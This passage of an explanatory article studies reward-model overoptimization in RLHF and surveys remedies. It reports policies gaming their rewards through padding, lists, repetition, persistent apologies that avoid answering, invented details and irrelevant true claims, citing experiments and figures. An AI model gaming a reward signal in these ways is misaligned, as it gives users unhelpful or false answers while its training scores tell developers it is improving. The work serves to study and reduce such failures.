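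In another run, the favoured word was "conduct", which is rare in the data but was error-free about 95% of the time. The policy translated a sentence about 66 countries reporting evidence of Zika transmission as saying that they "have been able to conduct the evidence". This translation is false, or at least meaningless, although the reward model had rated each marked word as safe. In the ellipsis experiment, the policy's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human reference translations, never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 for a policy trained without reinforcement learning.

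The experts' labels were sound, since an ellipsis is rarely a mistake where a translator chose to put one. But the data contained almost no clearly misplaced ellipses, and the policy produced thousands of them.

### Padding, lists and apologies

Ordinary preference data does little to train a reward model to check whether an answer fits its question, because both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt and usually both address it. Suppose one of the two answers is off-topic in 5% of pairs. A reward model that ignored the prompt but was otherwise perfect would have to guess in those pairs and would get about half of them wrong, so it would lose only about 2.5 percentage points of accuracy.

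After one epoch of training, the reward models of Malik and colleagues gave the highest score to the answer that addressed the prompt in 55% to 83% of cases, far more often than chance. In the other 17% to 45%, an unhelpful answer scored highest.

Eisenstein and colleagues show two chatbot replies of this kind, with scores from reward models trained on judgments of helpfulness. The first reply was off-topic, but a single reward model scored it positively. Adding the other models in the ensemble reduced the error. The second reply was long and never answered the user, yet every model in the ensemble scored it positively.

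After reinforcement learning, several habits had grown far beyond anything in the preference data:

- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. The summaries that people preferred in the training data were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected.
- The longest stretch of text shared with the original post also doubled.
- About half of the chatbot's answers became lists. In the preference data, roughly 8% of answers were lists, among both the preferred and the rejected ones.

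The lists are puzzling, since labelers showed no preference for them. Perhaps the reward models gave higher scores to responses with some feature that often accompanies a list, such as more separate suggestions. Eisenstein and colleagues don't investigate this.

These habits persisted even with ensembles that improved quality on average. For the Reddit summaries, reward models with 3 billion parameters picked the best of 64 summaries, and a larger reward model then compared the winner with a summary from the starting policy. The larger model rated the winner higher in 85.3% of cases with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90.0% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. Separate pretraining helped because it made the members' errors more independent. Two reward models from different pretraining runs picked the same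 summary out of 16 only 40% of the time, compared with 57% for two from the same run.

Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than best-of-64 does, and there the ensembles were less reliable. The next table covers the smallest reward models, which have 220 million parameters. It shows how the larger reward model scored the policy's summaries under a moderate and a weak KL penalty:

| Reward | KL coefficient 0.03 | KL coefficient 0.01 |
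|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| Average of five with separate pretraining | −0.34 | −0.82 |

The ensemble lost less than half as much but still overoptimized. These figures may understate the decline, because the larger reward model used to measure it had trained on the same preference data. The decline was sharper when measured with PaLM 2, a language model without that training. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree usefully about answers near the border between good and bad in their training data, but may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from that data.

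Repetition is another relevance failure under QA-Feedback's broad definition. Pang and colleagues trained a German-to-English translator with BLEURT, a model trained to predict expert ratings of translations, as the reward. Only 58 of the 247,157 translations in BLEURT's training data were highly repetitive, meaning that more than 40% of their three-token sequences were repeats. On long source texts, BLEURT gave highly repetitive translations an average score of 42.7 and ordinary ones 42.3, so it didn't penalize repetition. During training, the policy's long translations became more repetitive while its average BLEURT score on the test set rose from 63.9 to 65.5.

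Answers still commonly grow longer with much newer models. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained two chat policies against a Skywork reward model with several standard algorithms, two of which appear below. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model. The length-controlled win rate estimates what the result would be if the two answers were equally long. In MT-Bench, a language model grades each answer from 1 to 10.

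| Policy and training | Average length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, before | 2,218 | 15.8% | 15.5% | 6.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, GRPO | 3,012 | 25.6% | 22.7% | 6.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, REINFORCE++ | 3,252 | 26.4% | 21.4% | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, before | 1,899 | 22.6% | 22.9% | 6.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, GRPO | 2,216 | 32.6% | 29.5% | 7.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, REINFORCE++ | 2,192 | 31.8% | 29.3% | 6.8 |

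(The lengths are probably in characters.)

Answers became 15% to 47% longer. Correcting for length removes between a quarter and almost half of the gain in win rate, and the MT-Bench grades hardly changed. The raw win rate overstates the improvement because the judge also favours longer answers. The study measured neither relevance nor factuality, and a longer answer isn't necessarily less relevant.

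Huang and colleagues also describe a reward model that had learned to favor responses containing an apology. The policy trained with it apologized persistently and collected inflated rewards, and its training collapsed.

This failure would be hard to catch with a factuality test alone. "I'm sorry, I can't be certain who led Canada in 1920" contains no false statement, but it doesn't answer the question. The paper gives no figures for the case and doesn't explain why the reward model gave higher scores to apologies. Perhaps labelers preferred polite refusals when users asked for something harmful, and the reward model generalized this preference to harmless questions. Over-training might strengthen such a shortcut, but this case is not evidence that it did.

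### Wrong answers that people and judges prefer

Labelers can penalize only the errors they notice. Suppose a precise detail, such as a date or a name, makes an answer seem one point better, while a labeler who notices that the detail is false takes off three points. If labelers notice one invention in five, inventing a detail raises the average rating by

$$1 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.4$$

points. A reward model that imitated these labelers perfectly would teach the policy to invent details. Inventing stops paying only when labelers notice more than a third of the inventions. The fault lies in the labels, so neither more of the same data nor better-timed stopping would remove it.

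The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as compression. A reward reduces many qualities to one number, so very different responses can receive the same score. The survey's example is a valid proof and a fabricated argument that looks like one. If the fabricated argument is easier to produce, training will favour it.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the clearest numbers on these failures. It compares two existing reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, each with a similar model that answers directly. The questions came from six collections that call for long factual answers. VeriScore, an automatic claim checker that looks for evidence with Google Search, counted the supported claims in each answer. GPT-4o separately judged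 which model in each pair had given the more helpful answer.

| Reasoning model and counterpart | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Judge prefers the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B and Qwen 2.5 32B, all six collections | 38.3% and 51.4% | 27.3 and 21.9 | 68.0% |
| The same, hard questions from FACTORY only | 13.9% and 22.6% | 8.8 and 8.9 | 75.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3, all six collections | 44.7% and 55.0% | 27.0 and 30.7 | 55.0% |

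In the middle row, QwQ gave about the same number of supported facts as its counterpart but many more unsupported claims, and the judge preferred its answers three times out of four. If a judge like this supplied the reward, a policy could increase its reward by adding unsupported claims.

The comparison doesn't prove that training against such a judge made these models less factual. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues suspect instead that the cause was reinforcement learning for reasoning models concentrating on mathematics and programming and neglecting factuality. An unsupported claim also isn't always false, since the search may fail to find evidence for it. GPT-4o may also rate answers more or less favorably than people do.

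### What happens when the reward counts true claims

If judges can't reliably detect false claims, an obvious alternative is to check the claims and reward the policy for factual precision, the share that are correct. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found that rewarding precision alone made answers more factual, but the judge rated them less useful.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model wrote ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions, and the researchers trained it on the most precise answer to each question. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Selecting for precision made the answers less detailed, as it had in the summarization experiments.

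Next came reinforcement learning with GRPO on about 4,000 further questions. If an answer $y$ contains $T$ claims, of which $F$ are supported, its reward is

$$R(y) = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(y \succ y_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is a slightly modified precision, and the second rewards detail with diminishing returns. The third, called the relevance term, adds $\mu$ if a language model judges the answer better than the original Llama model's answer to the same question. This term also covers general quality, despite its name. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

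Varying $\lambda$ and $\mu$ shows what each term contributes. The results are averages over the six collections, and the win rate is the share of answers that GPT-4o preferred to those of the original model:

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
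| Precision, detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone did not produce sparse answers here. The total number of claims fell by about 12%, but more of them were supported than before. This fits poorly with the warning in the paper's introduction that a model rewarded only for factuality learns to write much shorter answers. The "+1" in the formula may explain some of the difference. With it, an answer with one correct claim scores 0.5 and an answer with nine correct claims scores 0.9, instead of 1 for both, so the policy can raise its reward by adding claims that are very likely to be correct.

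The answers became less useful in a different way. With precision as the only reward, the win rate fell to 43.5%. Adding the detail term lowered it to 36.9%, even though precision and the number of supported claims both rose. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that the policy had added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question.

In an early experiment, the model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. A claim checker would score that answer highly for both precision and detail.

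Other definitions of factuality also omit relevance. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires each claim to be correct and to follow from earlier ones, but a logically consistent answer to a different question would still count as correct.

Adding the relevance term to the precision reward raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%, but lowered precision by 1.6 points and the number of supported claims by about one per answer. Giving detail a heavy weight then led the policy to write almost twice as many supported claims as the original model, but the win rate dropped below 50% again.

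Controlling length did not solve the problem. In a separate run, the researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of answers without a reward model. The answers in each pair differed in precision by more than 10 percentage points but in length by at most about 10%, so that the policy couldn't simply learn to write less. Precision reached 67.8% and detail rose slightly above the original level, yet the win rate was only 37.8%.

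Over-training can't explain these results, because nobody trained a reward model on human judgments for the experiment. A general-purpose 70-billion-parameter Llama model checked the claims during reinforcement learning, and the original 8-billion-parameter model judged relevance. The policy drifted off topic because the reward omitted relevance, which even a perfectly accurate claim checker would not have measured.

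The size of the improvement in factuality is less certain than its direction. The study had no human evaluation, which its researchers considered too expensive, and the policy may have adapted to quirks of VeriScore. They reduced that risk by using different language models to check claims in training and in the final evaluation. The win rate is also an imprecise measure of relevance, since the judge may have rejected answers for other reasons.

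One pair of printed answers suggests that at least some of the improvement is real. The original model's answer about Bellevue Hospital in New York included an invented founder, an invented number of emergency visits, and a claim that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine worked there as a psychiatrist. The trained model's answer left out all three.

### One error against two irrelevant truths

A small example shows how much the exact formula matters. The question is again who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. The first answer names Borden and Meighen, explains the handover, and gets one of its ten claims wrong. The second states only that Canada is a constitutional monarchy and that its Parliament sits in Ottawa, which is correct but doesn't answer the question. The third makes twenty correct claims about the Canadian Parliament and doesn't answer the question either. Suppose the relevance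 judge prefers the first answer to the reference and rejects the other two.

| Answer | Correct claims | $F/T$ | $F/(T+1)$ | With relevance, $\mu = 0.1$ | With relevance and detail, $\mu = \lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On topic, one error | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 1.15 |
| Off topic, short | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Off topic, long | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.26 |

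Plain precision scores both irrelevant answers above the useful one, and adding a relevance bonus of 0.1 would only tie all three at 1.00. Even without a relevance term, the modified precision ranks the useful answer above the short irrelevant one because it penalizes answers with few claims.

The long irrelevant answer is harder to beat. It still scores higher than the useful answer at the relevance weight Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used, and the useful answer would overtake it only at a weight above about 0.13. Rewarding detail heavily widens the irrelevant answer's lead from 0.03 to 0.11. This fits the experiment, in which the win rate fell below 50% again at $\lambda = 0.1$.

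The weight of 0.1 nevertheless worked well in practice when the detail term was absent or small. In this experiment, GRPO compared four of the policy's answers to each question with one another. The policy started out with fewer than half of its claims supported, so it was unlikely to write an answer with twenty claims that were all supported, and the long irrelevant answer would rarely have been among the four. As the policy becomes more factual, it can write such answers more easily, and a fixed relevance bonus that was large enough early in training may become too small.

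## What keeps a reward model's errors from harming the policy?

A reward model's errors harm answers only if the policy learns to exploit them, so developers can intervene at several points. They can train the reward model differently, combine several reward models, retrain the reward model as the policy changes, or alter the policy's objective. Most tests of these remedies used a larger reward model in place of human judges and measured overall quality, so the remedies' effect on factuality and relevance must largely be inferred.

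### Softening the labels as training proceeds

Zhu and colleagues designed iterative data smoothing so that a reward model could train for many epochs without overfitting. Ordinary training treats every human choice as certain, so the chosen response keeps a label of 1 in every epoch. Iterative data smoothing changes the labels. Each epoch has two steps:

1. Update the reward model on the current labels. If the label is $q$ and the model gives the chosen response a probability of $p$, the loss is $-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$.
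2. Move each label part of the way towards the updated model's prediction:

$$q_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,q_t + \beta\,\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Zhu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.7 for language models, so a label keeps 30% of its old value at each update. After two updates, the original human choice has a weight of 9%.

The three-armed bandit shows how this treats a misleading result. Take the unlucky case again, in which the worthless arm 3 won its only comparison with arm 1, and keep the same small learning rate:

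| | A win for arm 1 over arm 2 | Arm 3's win over arm 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original label | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction after one epoch | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Label after the first update | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Prediction after two epochs | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Label after the second update | 0.64 | 0.50 |

After two updates, arm 3's win no longer counts in its favour. In the first epoch, a single comparison raises arm 3's score by only about 0.0005, while the comparison's label moves 70% of the way to the model's prediction. With fixed labels, arm 3 overtook arm 1 after about 600 passes, but with smoothing it never does. The labels of rarely compared pairs move to 50% for the same reason. All scores start equal, so the model first predicts 50%, and the labels reach that value before the scores have changed much.

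Smoothing also weakens sound evidence. Arm 1's lead over arm 2 settles at about 0.45, although the true difference is 1, because the labels soften before the scores reach that difference. The ranking is right, but the reward model is underconfident. A smaller $\beta$ would reduce this effect, and Zhu and colleagues used 0.001 in their own bandit simulation.

The theory implies a worse outcome, in which endless training would make all the scores equal. But the proof uses one shared label for both possible results of a pair, while the stated algorithm keeps a separate label for every comparison. With separate labels, training stops changing the model wherever labels and predictions agree. In the example, that happens when the model gives arm 1 a 61% chance of beating arm 2.

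A neural network might memorize a wrong label during the first epoch, before any update has softened the label. Its prediction would then already match the label, so smoothing would leave the error in place. Smoothing probably wouldn't have prevented the overfitting that InstructGPT's developers saw within a single epoch.

The method nevertheless worked on the HH conversations with synthetic labels. The loss on test comparisons kept falling until training converged. In the PPO experiment, which used a policy of 125 million parameters, true reward kept growing under the smoothed reward model but declined under the standard one. Both reward models came from the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss, so smoothing evidently helped in a way that early stopping alone did not. On the Reddit summaries, the two kinds of reward model differed little in loss and accuracy. Zhu and colleagues still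 report a significant difference between the policies, though they give the policy results only as curves.

They also restored the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch, because a bad set of labels could damage the model. The method as tested therefore includes some early stopping.

The experiment also suited the method because its labeling errors were random and independent. Smoothing would do little about a mistake that labelers make consistently, such as approving the bad Sudoku grids that ended in 7. The reward model learns such a rule from hundreds of examples, and once its predictions match the wrong labels, smoothing leaves those labels unchanged.

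### Preserving what pretraining taught the reward model

A reward model's scoring layer starts from random weights. Early in training, it can distort the hidden states, the internal vectors that carry what the model learned in pretraining. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* proposes keeping the original word-predicting layer alongside the new scoring layer. Both layers use the same hidden states, and the training loss is

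$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}.$$

In the simplest version, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ falls as the model gives the chosen responses a higher probability, so the hidden states have to stay useful for writing text as well as for scoring it. Two more complex versions, both based on DPO, did about as well with plenty of data but worse with little data.

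The same paper compares several remedies on one reward model, Gemma 2B. A margin loss demands a minimum gap between the two scores. Ordinary label smoothing makes every label less certain by the same amount, regardless of what the model predicts. Each cell gives the accuracy after training on 400,000 and on 40,000 comparisons:

| Training method | Comparisons from the training source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
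|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 / 68.8 | 73.4 / 70.3 | 71.2 / 69.1 |
| Margin loss | 72.0 / 69.6 | 75.0 / 69.8 | 72.6 / 71.0 |
| Label smoothing | 71.5 / 68.5 | 72.1 / 68.8 | 71.2 / 71.9 |
| Ensemble of three | 72.8 / 69.9 | 76.8 / 72.2 | 73.7 / 71.1 |
| Hidden-state regularization | 73.2 / 71.5 | 79.8 / 78.7 | 73.4 / 73.0 |

HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench contain prompts and responses unlike the training data. Regularization raised the reward model's scores by 1.1 and 2.7 points on comparisons similar to the training data, and by 6.4 and 8.4 points on HHH-Alignment. Larger gains on unfamiliar data would be expected if regularization helps with distribution shift. HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but the table combines them in one score, so it doesn't show whether the reward model got better at recognizing false statements.

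Freezing the pretrained network and training only a scoring layer on top did worst, with 63.8% on familiar data. The network evidently has to adapt without losing too much of its pretrained knowledge.

The researchers also tested the effect on policies, using 20,000 comparisons labeled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In best-of-n with up to 405 answers, the regularized 7-billion-parameter reward model raised the gold score by about 1.5 points, compared with 0.5 for the standard one. Under PPO, gold scores for the competing methods began to fall early in training, while those for the regularized model rose along with the proxy score. When the researchers flipped 25% of the labels, the regularized model's gold score still peaked above 1.0 and didn't drop much afterwards.

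None of these experiments used an over-trained reward model, so they don't show whether regularization makes extra epochs safer. This would be worth testing because, if lost pretraining knowledge explains why extra epochs lowered some factuality scores in Malik and colleagues' experiments, a training loss that protects the hidden states should help factuality in particular.

### Five reward models instead of one

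*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tests three ways to combine the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ of several reward models:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{min}}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{var}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i\big(R_i-R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2.$$

The minimum is the most cautious, since a response needs a good score from every member. The variance penalty lowers the score of any response on which the members disagree. Here is how each treats the correct answer A and the padded answer C from the Canadian example, with made-up scores and $\lambda=0.5$:

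| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | With variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| C, if the members disagree | −1, 0, 1, 2, 4 | 1.20 | −1.00 | −0.28 |
| C, if all overrate it | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.99 |

When the members disagree about C, a single extreme score is enough to raise C's average above A's, but both cautious methods still rank A first. All three methods choose C if every member overrates it.

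For the main experiments, the researchers trained five 44-million-parameter reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed, which determined the initial scoring layer and the order of the data. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores.

When used to choose the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles of reward models raised the final gold score by about 30% compared with a single reward model, and by about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With those wrong labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization, but taking the minimum or penalizing variance did not. Compared prompt by prompt, however, the gold model preferred the ensemble's choice only about 58% of the time.

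PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty (coefficient 0.01) stopped it without a noticeable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which gave up much of the possible gain.

Of these experiments, the ones with noisy labels come closest to over-training. All five ensemble members trained for five epochs on the same wrong labels, and their scores varied much more than those of members trained on clean labels. The members probably generalized from the wrong labels in different ways, so the ensemble could cancel some of the resulting errors. This wouldn't work in the three-armed bandit, where every member would be trained on data in which arm 3 wins and would move towards the same wrong ranking.

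An ensemble also fails to remove errors that come from something all its members share. For instance, if the comparisons contain only short answers, all five members can learn to reward answers for the number of names and dates they contain. Changing the random seed doesn't help, because the data still has no long, padded answers. Separate pretraining makes errors more independent, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that policies still overoptimized against separately pretrained ensembles when the KL penalty was weak.

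Some printed answers suggest that ensembles help more with rambling than with false statements. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained with PPO against a single reward model repeatedly said that the airport is a major hub, and invented two commuter rail lines. The answers chosen with the cautious methods were far less repetitive, but they gave the distance to Seattle-Tacoma airport as 10.7, 23.7, 43 and 70 miles, at most one of which can be right. This is only one prompt, and a model of this size may not have learned the distance.

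### New judgments for a new policy

If the policy has moved to responses that the reward model was not trained on, developers can have people judge those responses and then retrain the reward model, a process called iterated RLHF. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied how best to do this, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people.

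In each of the four rounds, the current policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. The gold model labeled the pairs, a fresh reward model trained on them for five epochs, and PPO then trained a 410-million-parameter policy for 6,000 steps. The main reward models had 70 million parameters, and most settings used eight random seeds.

Overoptimization decreased with each round as the reward models came closer to the gold model, but some remained after four rounds in every setting. For most methods, the gains in gold reward diminished after the third round.

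The best results came from pooling the comparisons from all rounds, and the Canadian example suggests why. Once the policy often writes answer C, new comparisons reveal C's faults. By then the policy hardly ever writes answer B, so the new comparisons contain almost nothing about B's wrong dates. A reward model trained only on those comparisons could overrate B, and the next policy could return to it. Pooling keeps the earlier comparisons that cover B's wrong dates in the training data.

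Pooling also gives the fourth reward model four times as many comparisons as the first, so some of its advantage may come from having more data instead of fresher data. The first had only 1,000 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did barely better than chance. Their models and data were different, but if the first reward model here was similarly weak, any additional data, fresh or not, would have helped it.

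The starting point for each new policy also matters. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting from the original fine-tuned model each round was robust, though it discards the gains from earlier rounds. Policies that continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimization. A better reward model can give a flawed pattern a lower score, but PPO learns only from answers the policy generates, and an overoptimized policy may rarely generate answers without that pattern.

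### Feeding the policy's internal states to the reward model

New judgments are expensive, and Ackermann and colleagues avoided them by reweighting old ones. Huang and colleagues also avoid them, with a method they call the Real-Time Aligned Reward Model, or R2M. It gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, which change as the policy does. Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the system saves the hidden states from its last layer.
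2. A small attention module extracts information from these states and mixes it with the reward model's own representation of the answer. The share of the policy's information grows during training.
3. After the policy update, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt become a new comparison. The attention module and the scoring layer train on it, while the rest of the reward model stays fixed.

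The last step is circular because the reward model is trained on labels it produced. In the Canadian example, C scores 2, A scores 1 and B scores 0. The model would therefore label C as better than B in the new comparison, and training on that label would strengthen the error that needed correcting. An additional loss term makes this riskier because it favours scoring one answer far above the others.

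The results were nevertheless good. The table compares R2M with simpler ways of updating the reward model, all with GRPO:

| Reward model | Llama 3 8B chat, length-controlled win rate | Reddit summaries, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.5% | 75.2% |
| Trained further on existing preference pairs | 31.5% | 66.3% |
| Scoring layer retrained on its own labels | 32.0% | 67.0% |
| Policy's hidden states, without retraining | 25.6% | 51.1% |
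| R2M | 35.6% | 81.0% |

With R2M, the reward model's accuracy on a test set of existing preferences rose from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%, depending on the policy. The reward model had no new human labels, so the policy's hidden states probably contain real information about quality. Replacing them with random noise removed most of the benefit. The Llama policy's average answer grew by only about 112 characters with R2M, compared with 317 under the frozen reward model. That suggests less padding, although a shorter answer isn't necessarily more relevant.

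In the second row of the table, further training of the reward model improved the chat policy by two points but worsened the summarization policy by almost nine, and the drop was similar with a different policy algorithm. Huang and colleagues don't report the reward model's held-out loss for these runs, so it isn't clear that they over-trained it. They say the additional pairs came from UltraFeedback, a chat dataset. If they used the same pairs for summaries, the reward model may have become worse at judging summaries because the further training was on chat data.

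### Changing what the policy is trained to do

A KL penalty depends only on how far the policy's probabilities move, so it is the same for a policy that has moved towards an excellent answer as for one that has moved just as far towards a padded one. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty worked like stopping policy training early.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, add a term that does favour particular answers. They work with DPO, which can overoptimize even without a separate reward model, as their smallest example shows. There are three possible responses and a single comparison, in which *a* beat *b*:

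| Response | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Starting probability | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| One solution under DPO | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| With the additional term | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The DPO loss here is $\log\big(1+(\pi(b)/\pi(a))^\beta\big)$. It reaches its minimum once $b$ has zero probability, no matter how the remaining probability is divided between $a$ and $c$. The policy can therefore produce $c$, the worst response, half the time without increasing its loss.

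The remedy, Regularized Preference Optimization, is to add a supervised loss on the responses that people chose:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\big].$$

Any probability the policy puts on $c$ now raises the loss, because it could have gone to $a$. Liu and colleagues explain the difference through the gradient. In DPO, the KL coefficient $\beta$ changes how strongly each comparison pushes the policy, but the push always raises the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's. The supervised term changes the direction of the push by raising the chosen response's probability relative to all other responses.

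The supervised loss term comes from a pessimistic principle. Each policy is scored with the reward function that gives it the least credit compared with the chosen responses, among those that fit the comparisons reasonably well. The goal is to find the policy with the highest score. Under some technical conditions, this problem is equivalent to DPO plus the supervised loss.

The derivation guarantees that the policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons. But the constant is so large that, with rewards between 0 and 5 and 100,000 comparisons, the bound at 95% confidence allows a shortfall of more than 70 points, when the largest possible shortfall is 5. The theory therefore supports the remedy but doesn't predict how much it helps. In experiments with two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Liu and colleagues report consistent improvements over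 DPO on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, both of which grade overall quality.

The supervised term helps factuality only to the extent that the chosen responses are accurate. If a labeler preferred an answer with an invented date, the policy learns to reproduce the date along with the rest of the answer.

### What each remedy costs, and which fault it treats

The remedies differ greatly in price. The assessments in the last two columns combine what the experiments measured with how each method works:

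| Remedy | Main additional cost | Over-training | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative data smoothing | One prediction per comparison and epoch | Tested, and it helped | Helps with rarely compared responses |
| Hidden-state regularization | A second output layer and loss | Plausible but untested | Tested, and it helped |
| Ensemble with cautious scoring | Training and running about five reward models | Helps if members err differently | Helps if members err differently |
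| Iterated RLHF | New judgments and policy training each round | Not addressed | Tested, and it helped |
| R2M | A small module, updated at every step | Not addressed | Better policies, but it labels its own data |
| Supervised loss | One more term in the policy's loss | Not addressed | Keeps the policy near chosen responses |

A developer worried only about over-training should probably try early stopping first, since it needs only a held-out set, and then iterative data smoothing. Neither method provides judgments of the responses that the policy will write later. Iterated RLHF does, but a developer can still over-train the new reward model in every round, even with better data.

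Combining remedies can work, as the ensemble with a small KL penalty did, but it can also multiply the computation required. Pooling the data over four rounds means training on one, two, three and then four batches of comparisons, for a total of ten instead of four. Wolf and colleagues also tried averaging the weights of successive reward models, which leaves only one model to run during policy training.

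None of these methods can add information that the judgments lack. The tests that used a gold model treated its scores as the truth, so their training labels were correct apart from random errors. Human labelers also make consistent errors. If they miss most invented details and overrate the answers that contain them, five reward models trained on their ratings would all learn the same mistake, and new judgments from the same labelers would reinforce it. The labelers would have to catch more of these details, which probably means giving them sources and time to check each claim.
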